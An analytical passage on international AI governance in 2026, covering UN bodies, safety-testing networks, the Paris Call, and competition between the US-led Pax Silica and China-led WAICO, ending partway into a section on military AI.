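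The Assembly appointed the panel by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records that Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia nominated because of that person's links to Russian state institutions.

The Pioneer's *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence* notes that American allies in Europe and Asia voted the same way as Russia and China, so the vote did not split the blocs. Paraguay joined Pax Silica eight months later, but most of Pax Silica's other members had supported the panel. Despite Washington's opposition, the panel includes two American experts as well as two Chinese experts, and two is the most that the rules allow from any country.

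### The Geneva Dialogue

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Any UN member could attend, and delegations from 163 countries did, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* adds that more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations attended. Attendance on this scale was an achievement in itself, because an earlier UN count had found that 118 countries took part in none of the main initiatives outside the UN.

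Despite its objections, the United States took part at a low level. It sent a senior adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

The meeting's only formal outcome was the co-chairs' summary. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists its four areas of "emerging convergence":

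- AI offers large benefits and carries wide-ranging risks.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop and govern AI.
- Developers and governments must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout an AI system's life.
- No government or company can govern AI alone.

The third of these is doubtful. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a commentary by three legal scholars on EJIL: Talk!, compared the statements that delegations submitted. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to international human rights law. The Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and neither did Türkiye or Japan. The scholars conclude that governments disagree about basing AI governance on human rights, and that access to the technology is the one theme on which they might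 make real commitments. But the disagreement does not follow bloc lines, since Japan is a close American ally and Uruguay belongs to the Group of 77.

The co-chairs wrote the summary, so no delegation had to accept its wording. This is also a reason to read Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) with care, since its headline attributes a shared demand to a conference that adopted none.

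Across some 1,500 written submissions to consultations before the meeting, governments also differed from most other groups, ranking help with building AI capacity first while the others put safety first. This helps explain why UN texts on AI cover training and computing power at such length. Governments vote on those texts, and most UN members need chips and skilled people more urgently than rules for models they do not build.

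Camelli and de Mooij hoped that the first two Dialogues would produce a "roadmap" with six annexes, including a common method for evaluating the most advanced models. They warned against two days of scripted national statements. The Geneva meeting did not produce a draft roadmap. According to Tanner and colleagues, some participants in a later expert discussion found the debate in Geneva abstract, while others thought the meeting gave poorer countries their first real chance to influence AI governance. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, also treat the Dialogue as a rare opportunity when other routes to cooperation are closing.

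The scientific panel presented a more substantial document in Geneva, a preliminary report written in three months. It estimates that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. It also finds that the length of software task that AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling them lag behind. The panel's co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend any policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. This makes the report easier for rival governments to accept, but leaves the Dialogue with no proposal to debate.

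The UN's telecoms agency launched another body in the same month, the AI for Good Global Commission. It brings together heads of state, UN officials and executives from American companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft and from China's ZTE. It aims to expand access to AI rather than regulate it. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports criticism that the commission has no members from universities or civil society. At the same event, Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible".

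Funding remained the largest gap. Baerbock told reporters in Geneva that governments would not set up a proposed UN fund for AI before September and that it was too early to discuss figures (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). The first Dialogue therefore identified the AI divide as a shared concern but provided no money to narrow it.

### Calls for a new institution

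Some governments wanted to go further, and on 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It asks companies for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. It also asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model's capabilities pass an agreed threshold.

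Twenty-two leaders endorsed the call for global oversight of frontier AI models, including those of Germany, Kenya, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the initial list (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). The signatories did not define the thresholds or commit to creating the institution.

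The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the proposal the same day. On 23 November he called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He cannot require them to do so, and his term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to press them to meet the deadline.

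Governments have two opportunities to shape the UN's work on AI. The second Dialogue meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and its co-chairs must consult governments on which AI issues to prioritise. The General Assembly can then consider expanding the mandates of the panel and the Dialogue when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, during the session that begins in September 2027. But resolution 79/325 schedules no Dialogue after May 2027. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise also doubted that the UN could achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on something specific, such as how to respond to incidents involving open-weight models.

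### The network of safety institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes grew out of a statement of intent on the science of AI safety, which ten countries and the EU signed at the Seoul summit. The signatories said they might share information about models, monitor incidents and create evaluations together. The network, which did not include China, first met six months later in San Francisco. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

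The institutes have run practical exercises that none of the larger groups has attempted. In the first, in 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same Meta model and found that small differences in method could change the results. Under any future agreement on safety thresholds, two governments could therefore test the same model and disagree about whether it had exceeded a threshold.

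For the second exercise, members tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Mandarin, Farsi and Swahili, for harms such as helping with crime or revealing private information. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker in languages other than English. A third exercise in 2025 dealt with AI agents and covered fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity. Governments and foundations had also pledged more than $11 million at the San Francisco meeting for research on AI-generated content.

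In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The new name dropped the word "safety", which Britain and the United States had removed from the names of their own institutes earlier that year. The technical work is much the same, but the change probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in, since measurement is a less contentious purpose than safety.

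The network's results are useful but limited. The tests used models that anyone could download, and the members published methods and findings but set no common pass marks. The results don't require any developer to change a model. The institutes get access to unreleased models through separate agreements between individual governments and companies.

### The Paris Call and the Manchester Compact

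On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, most of them by video, to agree on the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries signed: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, also signed, as did four research and civil society groups.

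ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) lists the leaders of Japan, the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone among the participants, along with the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. None of those four governments signed the Paris Call. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

The signatories made more detailed promises than governments made in Paris in 2025 or in New Delhi. They promised to develop a common framework for evaluating advanced models and to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format in a public repository. Developers promised to disclose known risks, admit qualified outside evaluators and build in ways to shut a model down. Governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who is liable for large-scale harm. The signatories listed the renamed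 network of institutes among the bodies that could make results comparable between countries.

The Call has no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), and the French safety group CeSIA objected that it lacked enforcement power. Its official versions also differ on verification. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories describe results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification" as urgent. The same sentence in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits verification. This may be only an editing slip, but verification is the hardest of the four to negotiate, and even a group of six governments did not publish one consistent text on it.

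Britain wants to take similar ideas to the G20, which includes both powers among its members (19 large economies, the EU and the African Union). On 30 November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain would seek agreement on it during its 2027 G20 presidency.

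In 2019 the G20's members, including the United States and China, endorsed voluntary, general AI principles drawn from those of the OECD, to which China does not belong. Because the G20 works by consensus, either country could remove any part of the compact it disliked, and independent checks on its own companies' models would be an obvious candidate.

### Did the narrower groups produce more?

| Initiative | Members | The two powers | Binding? | Money | Concrete output |
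|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Both signed | No | Britain funds the report's secretariat | International AI Safety Report |
| Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | US signed, China only attended | No | No joint fund | Company safety frameworks, promised separately at the summit |
| Paris summit, 2025 | 58 countries at first | China signed, US refused | No | $400 million for a separate foundation | A declaration |
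| New Delhi, 2026 | 86 countries and two organisations | Both signed | No | No joint fund | A declaration and voluntary projects |
| UN resolutions, 2024 | All UN members, without a vote | Each backed the other's | No | None | No new institution |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Experts from both, but US voted against | No | No new regular budget | A preliminary report and a first thematic brief |
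| UN Dialogue, 2026 | 163 delegations | Both attended | No | No new regular budget | A co-chairs' summary |
| Network of institutes | Nine countries and the EU at its launch | US only | No | Over $11 million in research pledges | Three joint tests |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Six countries and ten companies | Neither signed | No | None announced | None yet |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed for the G20 | Both are G20 members | No text yet | None announced | None yet |

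The broad initiatives produced less practical cooperation on testing, but not less overall. Both scientific assessments came from initiatives that included the two powers, while the joint tests came from a group without China. The Paris Call is the smallest group of governments in the table, but its promises are as voluntary as those of the 86 countries in New Delhi. It was less than a month old in early December, so its empty last column is weak evidence of whether it will work.

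The type of work explains this pattern better than the number of members. Scientists can summarise published research for rivals without giving either side an advantage. Testing can reveal how to misuse a model or get around its safeguards, so governments prefer to do it with countries they trust. Bletchley is the clearest comparison, because the host and the week were the same. Governments agreed to study the risks in a session that China attended, and some of them agreed to test models in a session that it did not attend.

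Paid staff also seem to matter. Britain's AI Security Institute alone has a budget of about £66 million a year, and it supports both the safety report and the network's tests. The summit declarations had no comparable team to carry them out. The UN panel is a partial exception. It wrote its first report without new money from the regular budget, but it summarised other people's research rather than running experiments.

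A table of outputs also leaves out influence on national policy, which may be the most important effect. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise said that the risk categories in the international safety reports now appear in Chinese AI law, where they guide work on tracking risks. If that is right, a report that China helped to commission has affected Chinese rules more than the network's tests could, although Chinese officials might have adopted similar categories anyway. It is also unclear how much the Seoul summit influenced the companies that published safety frameworks after it, because some of them had already written one.

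## How do Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization compete for members?

Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) recruit from many of the same countries. Through Pax Silica, the United States gives selected partners a place in the supply chains for advanced AI, while China uses WAICO to offer any state a vote in a new organisation and help with using the technology. By October 2026 the two coalitions had more than 60 members between them, and Kazakhstan was the only country in both.

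| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Non-binding declaration | Treaty |
| Start | Launched in December 2025 | Signed in July 2026 |
| Signatories | 7 at launch, 25 by August 2026, 26 by October | 29 on the first day, 38 by August |
| Who can join | States that existing partners trust and find useful | Any state, with the approval of WAICO's Council |
| What members get | Shared investment projects, planned faster customs processing, a part in supply-chain planning | Training, help finding suppliers and partners, a vote |
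| Membership of a rival coalition | The US State Department opposes it | The agreement allows it |

### Pax Silica and the AI Opportunity Statement

Pax Silica's founding text is a declaration with no legal force, so governments can join quickly without ratifying a treaty. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*, reports that members get access to shared investment opportunities in AI projects. In return, Washington hopes they will work on joint projects and coordinate their export controls.

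Coordinated export controls would be the most demanding part of membership because companies would have to give up sales. A country with a large chip industry could lose Chinese customers, while one that mainly contributes land and electricity would have little to restrict. But the declaration does not require members to adopt such controls, so how much a member gives up depends on its later agreements with Washington.

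In June 2026 the United States also gathered signatures for a looser text, the AI Opportunity Statement. Its 35 signatories agreed on a "common purpose" and a "shared vision" with the United States, which Stanciuc describes as a symbolic commitment. Pax Silica had only 25 signatories in August, so at least ten of the 35 governments had not joined it. The statement therefore gave Washington a list of friendly governments it could still recruit, but signing showed little about their intentions, because a government that also planned to work closely with China could sign without giving anything up.

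### What WAICO's agreement says

China's leaders present WAICO as a response to demand from poorer countries. In Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Xi Jinping describes it as an answer to the call of the "Global South", and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, calls it a "natural development" of an initiative on AI governance that Xi proposed in 2023. Under that initiative, countries should respect each other's sovereignty when they supply AI products abroad. Stanciuc reports that a week after the signing, China released a position paper for a UN meeting, in which it asserted every country's right to choose its own path in digital technology. WAICO does not examine its members' political systems, which is consistent with this emphasis on sovereignty.

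The WAICO agreement creates a Council, in which every member has one vote, and a Secretariat in Shanghai. Article 3 limits the organization to civilian AI and lists its functions, which include matching countries that need AI products with suppliers, building skills, encouraging open-source development, and aligning members' AI strategies, rules and technical standards (Magliveras, 2026).

Standards are the most contentious of these functions, because a country that adopts Chinese technical standards may find Chinese products easier to buy later. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from a European project that follows standard-setting in China, leaves open whether WAICO will be genuinely pluralistic or will lead members to adopt Chinese standards. Anna Sytnik, who sits on a Russian expert council on BRICS, a group of large emerging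 economies, points out in *Интеллектуальное большинство* (2026), a column for the Russian newspaper Kommersant, that the agreement provides no permanent, independent source of technical advice. Members with few specialists would have to rely on the Secretariat or on other governments, and China has far more specialists than any other member.

Article 10 opens WAICO membership to all states and sets no criteria, but the Council must approve each application. This makes WAICO a little less open than its founders suggest, because the Council could reject a state without showing that it had failed to meet any requirement. Under the ordinary voting rules, though, no single member could block an applicant, unlike in the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), where any member can.

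Nine states signed after the ceremony, but their signatures do not show how the Council will use this power. Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). No state had ratified the agreement by then, so there was no Council to approve them. The first test will come when a state that a leading member dislikes applies to join.

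The Council can meet only if two-thirds of all members attend. It tries to reach consensus, and if that fails, it can decide by a two-thirds vote of the members present and voting. If nobody abstains, the number of votes needed depends on how many states have ratified.

| Member states | Needed for a meeting | Votes needed if only that many attend | Votes needed if all attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
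| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

Magliveras gives slightly lower figures, 13 votes for an organisation of 29 members and one vote for an organisation of three, but two-thirds of 20 rounds up to 14 and two-thirds of two rounds up to two. His main worry still holds, because the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, and two governments could at first take decisions for an organisation meant for the whole world.

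Those early decisions could matter a great deal, because the agreement leaves the details of members' dues and the financial regulations to the Council, and Magliveras expects the Council's rules of procedure to define the chairperson's powers. States that ratify late may find these questions already settled. Britain and other American allies faced a similar deadline over the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in 2015.

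In the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), China has one vote, the same as Lesotho. If all 38 signatories sat on the Council and voted, China would need twelve others to block a proposal. But China hosts the Secretariat and is the agreement's depositary, the government that keeps the official text and receives ratifications. The Council must consider geographical balance when it chooses a chairperson, though Sytnik notes that no rule requires the post to rotate between regions. WAICO partly shares a weakness of Intersputnik, where members had equal votes but the Soviet Union supplied the satellites and launches.

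The Council will base each member's annual contribution on the system used by the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, which has ten classes of contribution and an extra one for the least developed countries. The Council may also consider a member's level of development and ability to pay, so dues probably won't keep poor countries out.

Donations are a bigger risk to the members' equality. With the Council's approval, WAICO can accept money from governments, companies, individuals and other organisations, and it can earn revenue from joint projects. Magliveras notes that a donation must not distort WAICO's purposes. But according to Sytnik, the agreement does not limit one donor's share or require a public register of donations or a procedure for conflicts of interest. If China paid for most of the programmes, other members might hesitate to outvote it even though the rules would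 allow them to.

Members of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) settle disputes by consultation, and none can force another into arbitration. A state may leave after giving at least a year's notice, compared with a little over three months for the Council of Europe's AI convention, and it must still pay what it owes. Under these terms, members have few obligations beyond their dues. WAICO could become more demanding if its Council adopted binding rules, which Magliveras considers possible, but a two-thirds majority would be difficult to reach in a group that includes Brazil, Iran and Vietnam.

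### Is the agreement in force?

In November China announced that it had become the first country to ratify the agreement, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*. On 18 November the Russian state broadcaster Vesti reported that the prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, had signed a decree accepting the agreement. The decree instructed the foreign ministry to notify China.

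The Russian business site Klerk reports that the agreement took effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for Mishustin's decree and may have confused the two. The decree could commit only Russia, and the agreement needs three ratifications to take effect. Only China and Russia were reported to have accepted it by early December, so WAICO's legal existence was still unconfirmed. One of the other 36 signatories may have provided the third ratification without attracting much attention.

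### Who has signed, and who benefits without signing

RIA Novosti (2026), a Russian state news agency, named all 29 original signatories of the World AI Cooperation Organization, and SESEC's list adds eight that joined later. Of these 37 states, SESEC places sixteen in Asia (including Russia), thirteen in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe (Belarus, Georgia and Serbia). No member of the EU or the G7 has joined.

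A Chinese government-linked centre estimates that the 37 states account for nearly half of the world's territory and population. China alone has 1.4 billion of those people, and Russia is the world's largest country by area, so the estimate is a poor measure of how many other states China has attracted.

Not all countries friendly to China have joined the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Sytnik counts seven signatories among the eleven members of BRICS: Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran, Russia and South Africa. Egypt, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates stayed out. When BRICS leaders met in Delhi in September, their declaration welcomed China's annual AI conference but did not mention WAICO, which Sytnik takes as a sign that they had no common position on it. India wants to speak for developing countries itself, and Sytnik thinks it might join only if WAICO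 proved genuinely multilateral and gave members real influence.

A state can benefit from Chinese AI without joining WAICO. The Korea Times' *As US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* cites AidData, an American research group that tracks Chinese development finance. AidData found Chinese government loans and grants for projects involving AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries. WAICO has 37 signatories besides China, so at least 40 of these countries have not signed. The leading recipients include Nigeria and Ghana, which have not signed, as well as Kenya, Senegal and Zambia, which have.

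Beijing has also promised to set up AI application centres with regional organisations and to give 30 countries a weather-warning system called MAZU. China made these offers alongside WAICO's launch but aimed them at developing countries in general. They might improve WAICO's image without giving any particular government a reason to join.

The World AI Cooperation Organization's membership growth seems to have paused. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, spoke of 38 founding states on 12 August, and a ministry spokesman gave the same number when China ratified in November. News of an American warning against joining both coalitions broke on 14 August, and the timing suggests the warning may have deterred other states. But the most interested governments had probably signed already, and the count of "founding" states may exclude any that joined later.

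### A Chinese-led study of fifteen AI bodies

A month before the signing, Guey and colleagues tried to measure how WAICO would differ from existing AI bodies. Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University in China and the fifth works at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro in Brazil. Both countries later signed WAICO's agreement. The researchers declared no competing interests and published all their scores.

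They chose fifteen prominent instruments and institutions to represent Western groups, UN bodies, regional strategies from the Global South, and Chinese initiatives. For each one, Guey and colleagues coded the entry gate, the formal machinery, the breadth of membership from 0 (a closed club) to 1 (universal), and the emphasis on helping poorer countries catch up, from 0 to 2. They also read the founding texts for seven families of principles and gave each family 0, 0.5 or 1 according to its emphasis. Five of the seven go into a single index:

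orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A text that strongly emphasised sovereignty and development, gave some emphasis to openness and safety, and gave none to rights would score (1 + 1 + 0.5) − (0 + 0.5) = 2.

| Instrument or institution | Entry gate | Orientation | Breadth | Help for poorer countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Any state | +2.0 | 1.00 | 2 |
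| BRICS statement on AI | Club | +2.0 | 0.40 | 2 |
| China's 2023 initiative | Any state | +1.5 | 1.00 | 2 |
| African Union strategy | Region | +1.5 | 0.33 | 2 |
| UNESCO recommendation | Any state | +1.0 | 1.00 | 2 |
| UN panel and Dialogue | Any state | 0.0 | 1.00 | 2 |
| Southeast Asian (ASEAN) guide | Region | 0.0 | 0.33 | 1 |
| GPAI | Shared values | −1.0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Shared values | −1.5 | 0.40 | 0 |
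| EU AI Act | Region | −2.0 | 0.33 | 0 |

The other five, all Western-led or like-minded, scored between −0.5 and −1.5. Guey and colleagues concluded that WAICO would fill a gap, since only China's own 2023 initiative also combined openness to every state with a strong focus on sovereignty and development.

The formula makes that position look less common than it is. With three principles on the positive side and two on the negative, the index runs from −2 to +3, and a text that fully emphasised all five would score +1 instead of 0. UNESCO's recommendation, which is open to every state, scored +1. Whether any other text shares WAICO's position therefore depends on where one draws the line between +1 and +1.5. The researchers would answer that UNESCO bases its work on human rights and WAICO does not. That difference is real, but readers can see it without the index.

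They also anticipated the objection that they had left out universal development bodies, such as the International Telecommunication Union and the development banks, and replied that these are specialised agencies, whereas WAICO would deal with AI governance in general. The reply is reasonable, but it narrows the claim. Many organisations already help poor countries with technology, and some are open to any state.

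The breadth score has a different problem, because it gave WAICO full marks based on which states were eligible to join, whether or not they had joined. Open eligibility does not by itself produce a large membership. WAICO has 38 signatories, while GPAI has 46 member countries, even though GPAI tests its applicants and scored only half as much for breadth.

The finding about development is more robust because it doesn't depend on the index. None of the eight Western-led or like-minded instruments received the top score for helping poorer countries catch up, while six of the other seven did. WAICO's founders appealed to a concern that the established groups had mostly treated as secondary.

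In June, WAICO scored lowest on formal machinery, with one point out of five. The agreement has since given it, at least on paper, a charter, voting rules, a defined membership and a secretariat. By the same method it would now score about four, the same as GPAI, and a working budget would raise its score to five.

### Did the study's predictions come true?

Guey and colleagues predicted that WAICO would attract mainly developing countries that were largely absent from Western-led bodies, impose no political condition on members, and share few members with GPAI. All three predictions can be checked against the public record.

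The list of signatories supports the prediction about developing countries. Most signatories are developing countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America, though there are exceptions, including Russia and the oil-rich states of Brunei and Oman. However, the prediction was easy to make. The researchers say they based it on reports already circulating about the countries China had invited.

Article 10 contains no political conditions, as predicted. But the Council has the power to approve applicants, so the prediction could still fail in practice if members began rejecting states for political reasons.

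Only three of WAICO's 37 named signatories, Brazil, Senegal and Serbia, also belong to GPAI. None of GPAI's 38 OECD members is on the list, and its five remaining members, Argentina, India, Malta, Saudi Arabia and Singapore, have not signed. If 37 of the UN's 193 members had joined WAICO at random, about nine of them would have belonged to GPAI, three times the actual number.

But GPAI membership does not seem to keep countries out of WAICO. Three of GPAI's eight non-OECD members (Brazil, Senegal and Serbia) signed, or 38%, compared with 34 of the 147 states that belong to neither GPAI nor the OECD, or 23%. With only eight countries in the first group, the difference could easily be chance. Still, the figures suggest that the split over WAICO is more between OECD countries and the rest than between countries that accept GPAI's values test and those that do not.

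Serbia's signature particularly worried CEIAS, a Central European think tank on Asia. A contributor to its discussion of WAICO called it a wake-up call that a European state had given early legitimacy to China's alternative to rights-based AI governance. But the contributor considered China's bid for leadership more aspirational than effective so far.

All three predictions held, but they cannot show which role WAICO will play. Guey and colleagues thought it would most likely become a caucus in which developing countries prepare common positions for larger forums, but considered that it might instead compete with Western groups or complement the UN. The same list of members would fit any of these roles. Evidence that members vote together on AI at the UN, or adopt common technical standards, would be more informative.

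### The dispute over joining both

Kazakhstan signed up to both coalitions within a few weeks, and it has economic reasons to want both. The Korea Times describes an investment deal of up to $10 billion, involving the American chip company Nvidia, to build a "data center valley" in Kazakhstan. Local officials reported a record $2.8 billion of direct investment from China in 2025. These figures show how much the country could lose by offending either side, though they don't measure the value of belonging to a coalition, because governments and companies agree such deals separately.

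American officials had celebrated Kazakhstan as Pax Silica's first member in Central Asia, partly because of its minerals. According to Stanciuc, Kazakhstan's decision to also join WAICO alarmed them and prompted the draft letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. The draft called the Pax Silica declaration "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment". At least ten of the 35 had not signed the declaration, so for them the letter would have set a condition for joining Pax Silica.

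The State Department refused to comment on what it called "purportedly leaked internal documents". It is unclear whether the department ever sent the letter. Sytnik notes that the draft was a political demand and was not based on any formal procedure for expelling a member. Kazakhstan has broken no rule of either coalition, since Pax Silica's declaration is not binding and WAICO's agreement lets members join other organizations.

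By October the State Department was making a similar argument in public. It told reporters that countries could not be trusted partners in Pax Silica "while substantively engaging in initiatives that advance a competing ...". The word "substantively" lets American officials tolerate a country that signed WAICO's agreement and did little else, or object to one that never signed but worked closely with WAICO's members. Third countries cannot easily tell in advance what would count as substantive engagement.

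China's embassy in Washington replied that the two powers should use their strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, says the tone differs because China has to win over third countries to build a coalition, while the United States already has a large network of allies. China therefore gives up less by having a generous membership rule, and it might see the same rule differently if it had the better technology to withhold.

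Other governments also want to keep both options. Indonesia, which supplies nickel and copper, has joined WAICO. Mari Pangestu, a senior economic adviser to its government, said the country should be able to belong to both groups and "choose the best system". Singapore is already in Pax Silica and says it is considering WAICO. If it joined, Washington would have to decide whether to expel a founding technology partner, which would be much harder than punishing a newcomer to deter others.

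China has reportedly also invited the European Commission, even though the Commission has signed the Pax Silica declaration. WAICO's agreement offers membership to states, so the EU would fit more naturally as an observer. SESEC says WAICO's Council can give observer status to non-member states and intergovernmental organisations. Bangladesh has already chosen to be an observer. Observer status might let a cautious government follow WAICO's work while telling Washington that it has not joined.

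Nothing published by early December showed that Washington had expelled Kazakhstan or that Kazakhstan had left either coalition. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, told The Korea Times that "everyone is hedging" and that Kazakhstan's position was precarious.

### When does a threat of expulsion work?

A simple model helps to explain which countries a threat like Washington's would influence. Suppose an exclusive coalition may expel members that also join an open one. A third state gains *a* from the exclusive coalition and *b* from the open coalition. If it joins both, the exclusive coalition expels it with probability *p*, and it loses all of *a*. Its choices are worth:

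- *a* if it joins only the exclusive coalition
- *b* if it joins only the open coalition
- (1 − *p*)*a* + *b*, on average, if it joins both

Joining both coalitions is better than joining only the exclusive one when (1 − *p*)*a* + *b* > *a*, which simplifies to *b* > *pa*. This means the state's gain from the open coalition must exceed its expected loss from expulsion. As long as *p* is below 1, joining both is also better than joining only the open coalition, because the state has some chance of keeping *a*.

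The model assumes that the state knows both values and cares only about its average gain. It also assumes that belonging to one coalition does not change the value of the other, that an expelled state loses only *a*, and that the open coalition never expels anyone. The last assumptions are that *p* is the same for every state and that the exclusive coalition actually expels dual members at that rate.

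Three states value the coalitions differently. State X gains 10 from the exclusive coalition and 3 from the open one, State Y gains 6 and 5, and State Z gains 4 and 7.

| Chance of expulsion | State X (10, 3) | State Y (6, 5) | State Z (4, 7) | Average number left in the exclusive coalition | Number in the open coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both | Both | Both | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | Exclusive only | Both | Both | 2 | 2 |
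| 0.8 | Exclusive only | Both | Both | 1.4 | 2 |
| 1 | Exclusive only | Exclusive only | Open only | 2 | 1 |

If the probability of expulsion is 0.5, State X would expect to lose 5 and gain only 3 by joining the open coalition, so it stays out. States Y and Z still join both. If expulsion is certain, State Y gives up the open coalition, but State Z leaves the exclusive one because it values the open one more. The threat then leaves the open coalition with two fewer members and the exclusive coalition with one fewer. The three states' combined gain is 23, compared with 35 when all three could join both freely.

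The exclusive coalition loses the most members when it is likely, but not certain, to carry out its threat. If the probability of expulsion is 0.8, States Y and Z still risk joining both coalitions, and the exclusive coalition keeps an average of only 1.4 of the three states. Washington would face the same problem if it expelled some dual members while leaving others unsure whether they would be expelled. It could avoid these losses by never acting on the threat, but other countries would eventually notice.

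Kazakhstan's decision to stay in both coalitions fits the model if it thinks expulsion is unlikely or values WAICO highly. Its behaviour alone does not show which, but there is some reason to suspect the first. The United States wants Kazakh minerals, so expelling Kazakhstan would hurt Pax Silica too, whereas expelling a country that supplies nothing scarce would do the coalition little harm. The probability of expulsion, *p*, therefore varies between states in practice, and a rule that officials apply only to countries the coalition does not need will do little to hold a supply-chain coalition together.

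An expelled state could also lose access to advanced chips, which American export rules can restrict whether or not the buyer belongs to Pax Silica. If those chips were worth 6 to State Y and the probability of expulsion were 0.5, its expected loss from joining the open coalition would rise from 3 to 6. That is more than the 5 it would gain by joining, so it would stay out. Washington's influence over third states probably depends more on chips than on the Pax Silica declaration.

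Many of the benefits of Chinese AI are available without joining WAICO, so *b* is smaller than it looks. If State Y could get 4 of its gain of 5 from Chinese technology through open-weight models and bilateral aid, joining WAICO would add only 1. A 17% chance of expulsion would then be enough to deter it from joining. Washington could keep such a country out of WAICO fairly easily, but doing so would barely reduce the country's use of Chinese technology.

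China could respond by reserving more of its training, funding or computing power for members, but WAICO's benefits would then be less open to non-members. The United States could instead object to countries using Chinese technology as well as to their joining rival initiatives, which would put much more of State Y's gain at risk. That would also strain relations with close allies. Takahiro Tsuchiya, a professor at Kyoto University of Foreign Studies, told The Korea Times that even Japan would not reject cheaper Chinese models for lower-risk uses.

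## Do rival powers join the same initiatives on military AI?

WAICO, the UN's scientific panel and the Council of Europe's convention all leave out military AI, so governments deal with it in separate summits, declarations and weapons talks. The United States and China have both joined some of these, but only when joining committed them to little or when each could block what it disliked.

Military AI ranges from software that schedules repairs to software that picks targets. Most of the diplomacy concerns autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets after a person activates them, without anyone approving each strike. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explains that the person who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. A remotely piloted drone is not autonomous if a human selects and attacks the targets,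 and some autonomous weapons use no AI.

### Why each side fears restraining only itself

At a 2026 summit, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" in which they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries remained unrestricted.

Suppose two powers each decide whether to deploy autonomous weapons. Each gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both deploy. If only one deploys, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other does, each does better by deploying, so both deploy and get 1, although both would prefer 3.

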